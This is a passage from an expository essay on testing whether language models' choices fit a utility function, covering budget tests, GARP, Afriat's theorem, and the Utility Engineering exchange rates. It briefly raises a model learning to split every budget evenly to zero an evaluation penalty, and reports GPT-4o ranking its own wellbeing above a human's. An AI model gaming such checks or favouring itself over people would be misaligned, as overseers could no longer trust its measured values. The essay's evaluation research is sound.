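Disagreement between the models' choices and their selling prices was 48.4 per cent at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7 per cent at the highest. The forced minimum fell only from 34.2 to 27.1 per cent. In most disagreements, the models chose the safer gamble but put the higher price on the riskier one, as people did in experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in the 1970s. Disagreement was rare when one gamble was plainly better than the other. If a selling price is a sum that the model values equally with the gamble, these answers form a cycle. No utility function then fits both the choices and the prices, and a scale built from one would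 differ from a scale built from the other.

### Recovering the costs of a mistake

A diagnosis is a gamble on whether the patient is ill. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used such gambles to infer how language models weigh different medical errors. They gave GPT-5 (at high and minimal reasoning settings), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout stylised cases of heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. In each case the model could diagnose the illness, rule it out, or defer the decision.

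Let p be the probability that the patient is ill. Diagnosing the illness has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false positive, ruling it out has an expected cost of p times the cost of a false negative, and deferring has a fixed cost. If a false positive costs 1, a false negative costs 4 and deferring costs 0.5, the best policy is to rule the illness out when p is below 0.125, diagnose it when p is above 0.5, and defer in between. The researchers inferred the costs from the decisions, using a random utility model to allow for inconsistency. Multiplying all the costs and the noise by the same positive number doesn't change the predicted choices, so the researchers could recover only ratios, such as the cost of a false negative relative to a false positive.

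Yamin and colleagues ran into Savage's problem. A missed illness matters only if the patient is ill, so decisions alone reveal only the product of the model's belief that the patient is ill and the harm it assigns to missing the illness. Suppose a model that never defers starts to diagnose an illness when it reports a probability of 0.2. This implies that it treats a false negative as four times as bad as a false positive. If it actually bases its decision on a belief of 0.4 at that point, the ratio is only 1.5. The researchers therefore asked the models separately for their probabilities and used the answers as a stand-in for belief. The estimates barely changed when they added random noise to the stated probabilities or averaged five repeated answers. A consistent bias across all the answers would be harder to detect, although the researchers also checked whether the stated probabilities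 were consistent with the decisions.

They then asked each model what costs it would use. The percentages below show how often a model's decisions matched the best decision according to the costs it stated, the costs the researchers fitted to its decisions, and the costs they fitted after giving it the true probability in each case.

| Model | Stated costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, true probability given |
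|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 82.2 | 89.8 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 74.6 | 99.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 61.3 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2 | 73.1 | 98.8 |

Models generally overstated how much worse a false negative was than a false positive, judging by their decisions. The fitted costs matched those decisions better than the stated costs did, partly because the researchers had fitted them to the same decisions. In some settings the models also deferred nearly every time, and a deferral cost close to zero fits that pattern without revealing much. Still, GPT-5 at minimal reasoning followed its stated costs in fewer than a quarter of cases, so its stated priorities were a poor guide to its behaviour.

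Yamin and colleagues also tried to change beliefs and costs separately. When a prompt specified costs, the fitted costs usually moved towards them, but they moved in the opposite direction in 12.5 per cent of settings for GPT-5 at high reasoning and 25 per cent at minimal reasoning. When given the true probabilities, the models deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen, although only their beliefs should have changed. Predictions that held the original costs fixed had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvement, compared with 0.75 for predictions that used the newly fitted costs. Expected utility theory treats beliefs and utilities as separate inputs to a decision, but in these models a change in one carried over into the other, so a cost ratio measured with one prompt can't safely be assumed to hold for another.

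### Values that resist a common scale

Deriving utility from gambles assumes that a chooser can compare any two options. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025) that utility functions neglect the possibility that some human values are incommensurable, with no common unit for weighing them. They also argue that a rational agent need not obey the expected utility axioms, and that the axioms don't determine which preferences are acceptable. Andrews concedes the last point, since a model can satisfy every axiom while pursuing terrible goals.

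The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who can't say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. A substitution test can show whether this person is indifferent by making one option slightly better, for example by saving a small museum along with the pyramids. Someone who was indifferent should now prefer the improved option. If the person still can't choose, they were not indifferent, and their preferences are incomplete. A test that forces an answer can miss this, because the person may pick each option half the time both before and after the improvement, which looks like indifference in both comparisons.

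Defenders of completeness can reply that the gap may come from ignorance, and that further reflection would close it. This is plausible for the price of an unfamiliar wine but less so for the pandas. They can also reply that gaps in one's preferences lead to losses. Suppose that A is better than A−, and that the chooser can't compare either with B. They might swap A for B and then B for A−, and end up worse off than at the start. But they can avoid this loss by never accepting something worse than an option they have already given up. Their choices then depend on their past choices, and some people would say that such a chooser has filled the gap along the way.

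I think the most practical reply is to weaken the theorem. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in 2004 that a suitable version of the other axioms, without completeness, yields a set of utility functions. The chooser prefers one lottery to another when every function in the set ranks it at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. A standard gamble then has no single point of indifference. If the functions give B utilities ranging from 0.4 to 0.8, the chooser prefers B for certain when the chance of A is below 40 per cent, prefers the gamble when it is above 80 per cent, and has no preference in between. A tester who requires an answer throughout that range will still get a switching point, and will report it as the utility of B.

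## Testing for a utility function with budget choices

Economists studying shoppers found a way to test for a utility function using only a finite list of choices. They record what someone buys at one set of prices, change the prices, and record what the same person buys next. They then check whether any utility function could explain the purchases.

### Preferences from purchases

Paul Samuelson, an American economist, laid the foundations for this test in 1938. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when another was available for the same price or less, the shopper has revealed a preference for the first. Samuelson's consistency condition, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that the shopper should not reveal the opposite preference on another occasion.

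Suppose somebody has 10 to spend on apples and pears, and we see two purchases.

| Price of an apple, a pear | Apples, pears bought | Cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 2, 4 | 10 | 8 |
| 2, 1 | 4, 2 | 10 | 8 |

On the first occasion, the shopper could have bought four apples and two pears for 8, with 2 left over for more fruit. Someone who always wants a little more fruit must therefore strictly prefer two apples and four pears to that bundle. The second purchase implies the opposite preference. No utility function can explain both purchases, because each bundle would need a higher number than the other.

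A contradiction can also run through a chain, with A revealed preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions of any length. Let xₜ be the bundle bought at prices pₜ, and let pₜ·x be the cost of a bundle x at those prices. Then xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ, and revealed preferred to it if a chain of direct comparisons leads from xₜ to xₛ. GARP requires that if xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, then xₜ must cost at least as much as xₛ at prices pₛ. Checking pairs of purchases is enough when there are two goods, but with three or more, longer chains must be checked too.

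### Afriat's theorem

A shopper who maximises a utility function, and for whom there is always a slightly better bundle nearby, will obey GARP. Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. If a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP, then some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains all of them. (On a concave function, extra amounts add less and less.) This is a representation theorem, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but a tester can check its axiom completely on the data in hand.

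The proof goes through a list of numbers. For each purchase we look for a utility level uₜ and a positive number λₜ, which acts as the value of an extra unit of money at that purchase, such that

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t.

*Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) contains a proof that sorts the purchases and fixes the numbers one purchase at a time, each from those already fixed. GARP is needed only for purchases that tie in the sorting. The utility function is then

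U(x) = the smallest, over all purchases t, of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ).

If the shopper could afford x at purchase t, then pₜ·(x − xₜ) is zero or negative, so U(x) is at most uₜ. The inequalities guarantee that U(xₜ) equals uₜ, so nothing the shopper could afford had higher utility than what they bought.

For the fruit purchases, the inequalities would require u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

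*Revealed Price Preference* (2018) describes one consequence of the theorem as remarkable. If the shopper's actual utility function explains the purchases, then a concave and continuous one does too, even if the actual function is neither. So no finite set of budget choices of this kind can show that a chooser's utility function lacks these properties.

### The critical cost efficiency index

One small mistake among many purchases is enough to violate GARP. Afriat therefore proposed the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how badly choices violate it. We count a bundle as a rejected alternative only if it cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. In the fruit example, each rejected bundle cost 8 out of 10. The two comparisons contradict each other when e is above 0.8 but not at 0.8, so the index is 0.8.

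Researchers commonly read an index of 0.8 as meaning that the shopper wasted 20 per cent of the money. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste implies some goal the shopper could have reached more cheaply, and that goal can't be utility, because no utility function fits the choices. The goal could instead be just to own the same bundles, but then the saving doesn't always match the index. In the fruit example, buying each bundle at the other's prices costs 16 instead of 20, a saving of 20 per cent. In another pair of purchases that Echenique gives, the index is also 0.8, but the same swap saves 35 per cent.

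The accurate but more awkward reading of an index of 0.8 is that there is a utility function for which no bundle costing less than 80 per cent of the budget was ever better than the one bought. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends the index on this reading and treats it as straightforward to interpret.

That defence doesn't make the index a good way to rank choosers. Echenique imagines Alice and Bob, who each switch between the same two preferences, one for spending 90 per cent of the budget on the first good and one for spending 90 per cent on the second. Alice follows the same preference in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. Alice is steadier, but both score 0.8 at the prices in the example. The index depends on the worst contradiction, not the number of contradictions, so a model that makes one bad choice in a hundred can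 score the same as one that makes fifty.

### Why a pass may mean little

A chooser who divides a budget of 10 at random between apples and pears would usually pass the fruit test. The two purchases conflict only if the chooser spends at least two-thirds of the budget on the more expensive fruit both times. The chance of that is one in three for each purchase, so a random chooser passes eight times in nine. A test's power is its chance of detecting a chooser who has no stable preference, and here it is one in nine.

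More budgets raise the power of the test, because every new purchase can conflict with all the earlier ones. Adding goods makes the choice more complicated but lowers the power, as Crawford and Tian (2026) prove in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*. In their example with two budgets, 82 per cent of possible choices satisfy GARP when there are two goods and 95 per cent when there are three. If the number of budgets is fixed and prices keep varying across goods, the share approaches 100 per cent exponentially fast as goods are added.

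The fruit example shows why. Spending 5 on each fruit at the first prices buys five apples and two and a half pears, which would cost 12.5 at the second prices. That is over budget, so the two purchases cannot contradict each other. A contradiction arises only when spending leans heavily towards the goods that are cheap in the other budget. With hundreds of goods, almost every random way of dividing the money is fairly even, just as almost every long run of coin tosses is about half heads. Crawford and Tian also found that the experiment redesigns they examined slow the loss of power but do not stop it.

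### GPT-3.5 with 100 points to spend

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave this test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. They told it to act as a human decision maker and to divide 100 points between two commodities at 25 pairs of prices. Depending on the set of tasks, the commodities were two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for itself and for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each set of 25 tasks 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans.

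GPT-3.5 satisfied GARP in between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs, depending on the domain. Its average index was at least 0.997 in every domain, higher than the human average. In one variation, the researchers reworded the prices from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit". In another, they replaced the free division of the budget with eleven fixed options from the budget line.

| Average index | Risk | Time | Social | Food |
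|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, original wording | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5, original wording | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT-3.5, prices reworded | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, eleven options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

Rewording the prices does not change the available bundles, so a chooser who cares only about the commodities should choose as before. GPT-3.5's scores fell after the rewording, and human scores fell by less. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 fell back on common phrases such as "50-50 split" when the format was unfamiliar.

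Chen and colleagues checked whether their test had the power to detect violations of GARP. Of the simulated choosers who divided the points at random, 99.9 per cent broke GARP, so the near-perfect scores were not luck. Further checks, including one that resampled the subjects' answers, also led them to conclude that the test could detect violations. The test was good at ruling out random behaviour, but a pass doesn't show where regular behaviour comes from.

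Some regular behaviour has little to do with the goods. A program that always spends half its points on each commodity will never break GARP, because it acts as though it were maximising the product of the two amounts. GPT-3.5 did respond to prices, so it wasn't following that rule, but its fitted utility functions were suspiciously alike. They had in effect the form

αx^ρ + (1 − α)y^ρ,

where α is the weight on the first commodity and ρ governs how readily the chooser swaps one for the other. Across all four domains, α for GPT-3.5 lay between 0.501 and 0.512, and ρ between 0.466 and 0.520. For humans, α ranged from 0.513 to 0.735 and ρ from 0.330 to 0.981. Now take a program that divides its points in proportion to the two exchange rates in the question, so that if a point buys 0.6 units of one good or 0.3 of the other, two-thirds of the points go on the first. Its α and ρ would both be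 exactly 0.5 whatever the goods were. Nobody has shown that GPT-3.5 did this. Still, a preference that is the same for tomatoes as for a stranger's income looks more like a way of doing the exercise than a taste for anything.

### Roles and moral questions

Later tests gave much more mixed results. In *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, Wen (2025) ran similar budget tasks on OpenAI's o1-mini, instructing it to act as a biotechnology expert, an economist, or an assistant with no specialism. The average index was 0.916 and 0.850 in the two batches without a specialism, but 0.298 for the economist and 0.127 for the biotechnology expert.

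Roles in the prompt apparently made the model much less consistent, but they made its contradictions larger without reliably making them more common. The agents without a specialism broke GARP in 99 and 70 of 100 runs, compared with 88 for the biotechnology expert and 100 for the economist. The biotechnology expert's index is extremely low. In the fruit example, even a shopper who always spent everything on the more expensive fruit would score 0.5. Misread tasks or malformed answers may account for part of the drop. Wen also reports an average of 0.873 for the GPT model of Chen and colleagues, which is below all four figures they published, so I would not rely on the comparison between the two studies.

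Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, adapted the method to moral questions. He asked 39 models five questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings or to use personal data without consent for the good of society. Answers ran from 0 to 5, and in each of 160 rounds the model had to pick one complete set of answers from a restricted menu. The menus acted as budgets because they did not always include the answers a model liked best. No model fully satisfied GARP. Seven had a higher consistency index than 95 per cent of 1,000 randomly generated sets of choices, while about two would be expected to do so by chance. One reply from Mistral Medium included a note that its selection was random because it had no personal preferences.

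### Checks without labels

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews proposes using theorems like Afriat's as routine checks on AI models. A tester generates artificial choice problems, collects the model's answers, and computes a penalty that is zero when the answers satisfy the axioms. The checks are "label-free" because nobody has to supply correct answers or human ratings. Developers could report the penalty as an evaluation or use it in training. Because the axioms are necessary and sufficient for the kind of rationality being tested, no further test of the same answers could show that a passing model lacks it.

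The simplest of Andrews's three checks covers stated probabilities and rests on a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Suppose a model gives a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and a 60 per cent chance of no rain. Someone can sell it a bet on each outcome at those odds, with a stake of 0.5 per bet. The seller collects 0.6 in total and pays out 0.5 whatever the weather, a sure profit of 0.1. De Finetti proved that a sure profit is possible exactly when the stated probabilities don't fit any probability measure. The penalty is the largest sure profit possible when the stakes add up to at most 1, here 0.1.

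For budget choices the penalty is one minus the efficiency index. It can be zero despite a GARP violation when a rejected bundle costs exactly as much as the one bought. Suppose apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and a shopper spends 10 on two apples and four pears when four apples and three pears also cost 10. When apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, the shopper buys the four apples and three pears for 11, although the first bundle costs only 8. These choices violate GARP, but any e below 1 removes the first comparison, so the index is 1. Andrews proves that this problem has zero probability if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range, provided that the model spends its whole budget and each choice depends only on the prices and income in that choice.

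Andrews would also fix one role for each batch of questions, since there is no clear reason why a model's choices as a forecaster should be consistent with its choices as a grocer. The tester would word each problem in a batch several ways and count any inconsistencies between the model's answers, a test on which GPT-3.5 would have done badly.

He suggests that budget tests may be more demanding with more goods and budgets than the two goods and limited number of budgets that Chen and colleagues used, because asking models questions costs little. Crawford and Tian's theorem qualifies this, since asking a model about a thousand budgets makes the test harder, but asking about a thousand goods with the same number of budgets makes it easier to pass. Training also adds the risk that a model learns to split every budget in half, which would bring the budget penalty to zero.

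### One belief and one utility function

Andrews's third check concerns choices under uncertainty, where the tester must explain the model's choices by a belief and a utility function together. The goods are now claims that each pay one pound if a particular state occurs, such as rain. Echenique and Saito (2015) proved in *Savage in the Market* that a finite set of purchases satisfies their axiom if and only if one probability for each state and one concave utility function for money account for all the purchases.

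Their axiom is stricter than GARP, as a small example shows. Suppose a model makes these two purchases:

| Price of a rain claim, a dry claim | Claims bought | Cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 4 rain, 2 dry | 10 | 9 |
| 1.5, 1 | 3 rain, 3 dry | 7.5 | 8 |

The first bundle is revealed preferred to the second. The second is not revealed preferred to the first, because the first exceeded the budget when the second was chosen. The two purchases therefore satisfy GARP, and some utility function over pairs of claims explains both.

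No single belief about the chance of rain explains both purchases if the model's utility function is smooth and concave. In the second purchase, the model gets three pounds whether or not it rains, so an extra pound is worth the same to it in either state. It should then buy equal numbers of rain and dry claims only if the price ratio matches its odds, which puts rain at 3 to 2. With those odds, the first purchase is optimal only if an extra pound is worth a third more to someone with four pounds than to someone with two, which contradicts concavity. The model held more rain claims and fewer dry ones when rain claims were relatively more expensive.

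The general axiom compares payoffs in pairs, with the larger payoff first. Each state and each purchase must appear as often in first place as in second, so that the unknown probabilities and value of money at each purchase cancel out. Each pair has a price ratio, which is the price for the first payoff divided by the price for the second, and the product of these ratios must be at most 1. In the example, the pairs are 4 and 3 rain claims, and 3 and 2 dry claims. The product is (2/1.5) × (1/1) = 4/3, so the choices violate the axiom.

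To get a graded score, Andrews multiplies the larger payoff in each pair by a fraction e, counts the pair only if the result still exceeds the smaller payoff, and takes the largest e at which the axiom holds. Here that is 0.75, because 0.75 × 4 no longer exceeds 3, so the penalty is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

People often fail this joint test. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, found that most of their subjects' choices fitted some utility function. Subjects responded to prices in the direction expected utility theory predicts, but less strongly than it requires. The worst-case rule that allows for ambiguity aversion did not explain any more of the choices. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no such test on a language model. A failure would need careful interpretation, because the basic version excludes ambiguity aversion and assumes that a pound is worth the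 same in every state. Weaker versions relax both restrictions.

### Many functions fit

A model that passes all of these tests has shown that some utility function fits its choices, but usually a great many do. Let a shopper with 10 to spend buy four apples and three pears at prices 1 and 2, and three apples and four pears at prices 2 and 1. Each time, the other bundle would have cost 11, so GARP holds. Afriat's construction gives, for x apples and y pears,

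U(x, y) = the smaller of x + 2y − 10 and 2x + y − 10,

which rates both bundles at 0. If we add 0.5 to the second expression, the new function explains both purchases equally well but ranks three apples and four pears higher. If we add 0.5 to the first expression instead, four apples and three pears come out ahead. The data can't settle which bundle the shopper prefers. As *Revealed Price Preference* explains, the functions that fit must agree on a pair of purchased bundles only when a chain of revealed preferences connects them. Even where they agree, the numbers are only ordinal.

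More data narrows the range of preferences that fit the choices, but no finite amount reduces it to one. According to *Preference Identification* (2018), a tester can learn a preference as precisely as desired from enough choices, given suitable conditions on the options, the preferences and the sequence of questions. It isn't enough for the preferences to be continuous and the questions to cover the options densely. According to *Recovering utility* (2023), even when a theorem singles out one utility function for a complete preference, functions fitted to larger and larger sets of choices may converge to a different one. All of these results assume that one fixed preference produces all the choices. GPT-3.5 didn't meet that condition, since its choices changed when the researchers wrote the same prices another way.

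## Forced choices and exchange rates in language models

Budget tests work only for goods that come in amounts and have prices. Many outcomes an AI system might have preferences about have neither, such as preventing a death or avoiding a shutdown. Researchers instead describe each outcome in a sentence and make a language model choose between two sentences at a time. With enough of these choices, they can assign every sentence a utility. Some also report exchange rates, such as ten American lives for one Japanese life, which requires several more assumptions.

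### Utilities from pairs of sentences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote a list of 500 outcomes. Some concerned the model itself ("You receive a kayak", "You become a fry cook at McDonald's") and others the world, such as a 10 per cent fall in global poverty or an asteroid strike. The researchers presented two outcomes at a time as observations about the world, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They always asked each question with the options in both orders, in most experiments ten times per order. A model that picked x over y in 14 of 20 answers had a choice frequency of 0.7. They tested 23 models, from very small ones to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models.

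Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about repeatedly. The researchers began with a random selection in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted utilities to the answers. They then added pairs of outcomes that had similar fitted utilities and had appeared in few comparisons so far. Pairs with very different utilities add little information because the answer is easy to predict. Mazeika later gave the number of pairs as about 2n log n for n outcomes, or roughly 6,200 for 500 outcomes if the logarithm is natural.

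*Utility Engineering* uses Thurstone's model to turn choice frequencies into utilities, giving each outcome its own mean and variance. The mean is the outcome's utility. The paper uses the term "utility engineering" for the wider programme of working out a language model's utilities and then changing the ones people object to.

Asking about only a small share of the pairs leaves some errors in the fitted utilities. A critic who reran the experiment found that the utilities sometimes ranked $600,000 above $800,000, although models rarely make that mistake when asked directly. Mazeika replied that noisy data will swap some neighbouring amounts, and that they were mostly in the right order when the team asked about every pair.

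### How well a single ranking fits

The researchers held back some pairs and checked how often the fitted utilities predicted the model's usual answer. Accuracy rose steadily with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge that they used to measure capability. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven newer models in four subject areas and predicted 94.4 per cent of held-back choices on average. It then examined separately whether those preferences affect how the models work.

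Mazeika and colleagues also drew random triples of outcomes and looked for cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples formed one, compared with 25 per cent for a chooser who answers at random. The figure is low partly because the outcomes on the list differ so widely in value. Cycles are a risk mainly among outcomes of similar value, and many of the triples are as easy to rank as an asteroid strike, a kayak and half a million dollars.

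The evidence on completeness is weaker. The researchers took decisiveness as a sign of complete preferences and found that larger models were more decisive. But a model that is indifferent between two options also has complete preferences, and a prompt that accepts only "A" or "B" can hide a gap in preferences like the one between the pyramids and the pandas.

Their most informative check used gambles. They fitted a utility to a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, as if it were any other outcome, then compared it with the average utility of the two prizes. The gap shrank as models became more capable. In Thurstone's model, the spacing between utilities comes from how inconsistently a language model chooses, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derived it from the odds at which a chooser accepts a gamble. The two spacings need not match, so partial agreement between them on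 the same outcomes is the kind of evidence Bridgman's critics asked for before giving two procedures one name.

### Testing an ordering when answers vary

Programs that fit Luce's rule or Thurstone's model return utilities even for answers that no ranking could have produced, so one should test for a ranking first. *Do large language models rank moral values?* did so for five language models, all with reasoning switched off. The models read pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and had to name the worse act in each pair. One pair was a boy throwing rocks at cows and a student copying a classmate's answers in an exam. The descriptions covered seven kinds of wrongdoing, including physical harm, hurt feelings, unfairness and disloyalty, which make 21 pairs. With six sets of descriptions and two orders of presentation, each model produced 12 sets of choices, for 60 in total.

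The researchers obtained a probability for each choice and tested these probabilities against three models. The weak utility model requires a single ranking that the chooser follows at least half the time on every pair, and the high certainty model raises this threshold to nine times in ten. The general random utility model allows many rankings, but the probabilities must match those of someone who draws one ranking at random for each choice. Thurstone's model is a special case of this third model.

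These tests can disagree, as small examples with three options show.

| P(x over y) | P(y over z) | P(x over z) | Weak utility | High certainty | Random utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Fail | Fail | Pass |

In the second row, every ranking the chooser draws must put x above y and y above z, and therefore x above z, so the last figure would have to be 1. In the third row, the majority choices form a cycle, but a mixture of rankings can still produce them. For example, the chooser could draw equally from the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy 80 per cent of the time, and equally from their reverses otherwise. With three options, choices pass the random utility test exactly when P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) is at most 1 for every ordering of the three. With seven options that condition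 isn't enough, so the researchers used a computer to check whether some weighted average of all 5,040 possible rankings reproduced the 21 probabilities.

Of the 60 sets of choices, 36 passed the weak utility test, 8 the high certainty test and 13 the random utility test. The weak utility result is good evidence of structure, because only 0.24 per cent of the possible ways to decide 21 pairs form a ranking. The random utility result is harder to interpret. A chooser who picks A over B with probability 0.99, B over C with probability 0.99 and A over C with probability 0.90 fails the test, since 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.90 is more than 1, but few people would call that chooser confused. Still, Thurstone's model implies both the weak and random utility conditions, so at most 13 of the 60 sets could fit it exactly.

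Reversing the order of the options in each pair changed the ranking, or made a violation appear or disappear, in 26 of 30 combinations of model and description set. In one set, xAI's Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong in one order and the second least bad in the other.

Mazeika and colleagues had already found such effects. When GPT-4o had no strong preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever option had that label, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". The researchers propose that this is how a model expresses indifference when it is forced to choose. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities then predicted held-out choices much better. But averaging would also improve the predictions if the habit were a bias unrelated to indifference, because it removes the bias in either case. Improving one option slightly, as in the pyramids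 example, would be a better test, since an indifferent model should then pick it in both positions.

Averaging can also create a ranking that the separate sets of choices don't show. When the moral-values researchers averaged each model's 12 sets of choices, four of the five models passed both the weak utility and the random utility tests, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. That order resembles the one most people give. But one of the four, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had failed the random utility test on all 12 of its separate sets, and for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings they had produced. Averaging can destroy a ranking too. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, in the order of the table's columns, fit the ranking xyz, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 fit yzx, but their averages of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45 form a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues averaged only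 over orders and repeated answers to the same question, so the distortion is probably smaller in their data, though nobody can tell how small from the averaged figures alone.

### Better versions of the same outcome

A utility function that fits a model's choices among 500 sentences may be a poor guide to its choices involving a new one. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore checked whether a model's choices respond sensibly when an outcome gets better or worse. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B, barring special circumstances.

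The researchers took outcomes from the earlier list and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a ladder. *Incoherent Values?*, MINT Lab's summary of its own study, shows the ladder built around "A human is happy for ten minutes". It runs from ten minutes of faint contentment to ten minutes of happiness more intense than anything the person has ever felt. The study kept only the ladders whose order a second model, GPT-5.5, agreed with, which left 100 of 146.

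The models then chose between each of the seven steps and 30 fixed alternatives, with 20 answers per pair. If p₁ to p₇ are the shares of answers in which the model picks each step over a given alternative, a coherent chooser should satisfy

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

Ajayi and colleagues call this strict monotonicity, although a curve that stays level also passes. Each model produced 3,000 such curves.

Only some dips are contradictions. Suppose a model usually picks the third step over saving an alligator, saves the alligator rather than take the fourth step, and prefers the fourth step to the third when offered both. These choices form a cycle, so no ranking fits them. A fall from 0.95 to 0.90 also breaks the inequality, but the model still prefers both steps to the alligator. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a Chinese model, had two dips on this ladder, from the third step to the fourth and from the sixth to the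 seventh.

On average, only 59.5 per cent of curves rose without a dip. The same models chose the better step 97.3 per cent of the time when two steps of one ladder were compared directly, so they could tell the steps apart, but their choices did not consistently reflect the improvements when a step was compared with something else. The table covers six models that the researchers ran with reasoning off and on. "Detectable trend" is the share of curves in which choices tended to follow the steps to a statistically reliable degree.

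| Model | No dips, reasoning off (%) | No dips, reasoning on (%) | Detectable trend, off (%) | Detectable trend, on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |

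Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more coherent but size does not. All three GPT-5.4 models improved a great deal with reasoning, and the smallest with reasoning beat the largest without it, but GLM-4.5 Hybrid got worse. The last two columns show that reasoning also made a detectable trend rarer in every one of these models. A model can pass the test without attending to the steps if it always saves the alligator, which gives a level curve at 0, or always answers "A", which gives a level curve at 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, also had a notably flat average curve. Some of the gain from reasoning may therefore come from firmer choices, which leave fewer places for a dip, rather than from greater sensitivity to how good each option is.

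The test is also harsh on random variation. Ajayi and colleagues illustrate a passing curve with shares of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90. If those were a chooser's true probabilities and the 20 answers at each step were independent, chance alone would produce a dip more than half the time. The researchers limited this problem by setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model give its most probable answer, so most repeated answers should agree. Most dips were also small, since the closest curve without any dips accounted for 93 per cent of the variation on average. The models' choices therefore follow the steps, but too roughly to support a fine ranking. The comparison of subject areas rests on less evidence, because religion, one of the two weakest categories, contained only one ladder.

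### What "ten lives for one" requires

The most widely quoted results in *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and the lives of roughly ten Christians for that of one atheist. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

An exchange rate in the strict sense depends only on how a model ranks outcomes. Suppose a model is indifferent between saving ten Americans and saving one Japanese person, so both outcomes have a utility of 3, while saving one American has a utility of 2. Squaring the utilities gives 9, 9 and 4, which preserves both the order and the tie. The ten-to-one exchange rate stays the same under any change to the utilities that preserves their order.

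A tie between ten American lives and one Japanese life doesn't show that a Japanese life is worth ten times as much. That claim compares the utilities of one Japanese life and one American life, here 3 and 2. Their ratio is 1.5 on the original scale, 2.25 if we square the utilities, and about 1.08 if we add 10 to them instead. The ratio would be meaningful only if the scale had a true zero, which the tie doesn't supply. The tie also doesn't show that a hundred American lives would tie with ten Japanese lives.

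In practice nobody finds the tie by asking. The researchers offered a fixed list of quantities of each good, fitted utilities to those outcomes, and drew a curve through them:

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of units, and a and b are constants for that good. To find how many American lives match one Japanese life, they read off the point where the American curve reaches the utility of the Japanese life. A logarithm often fitted GPT-4o's utilities very closely, and they dropped any good for which it fitted badly.

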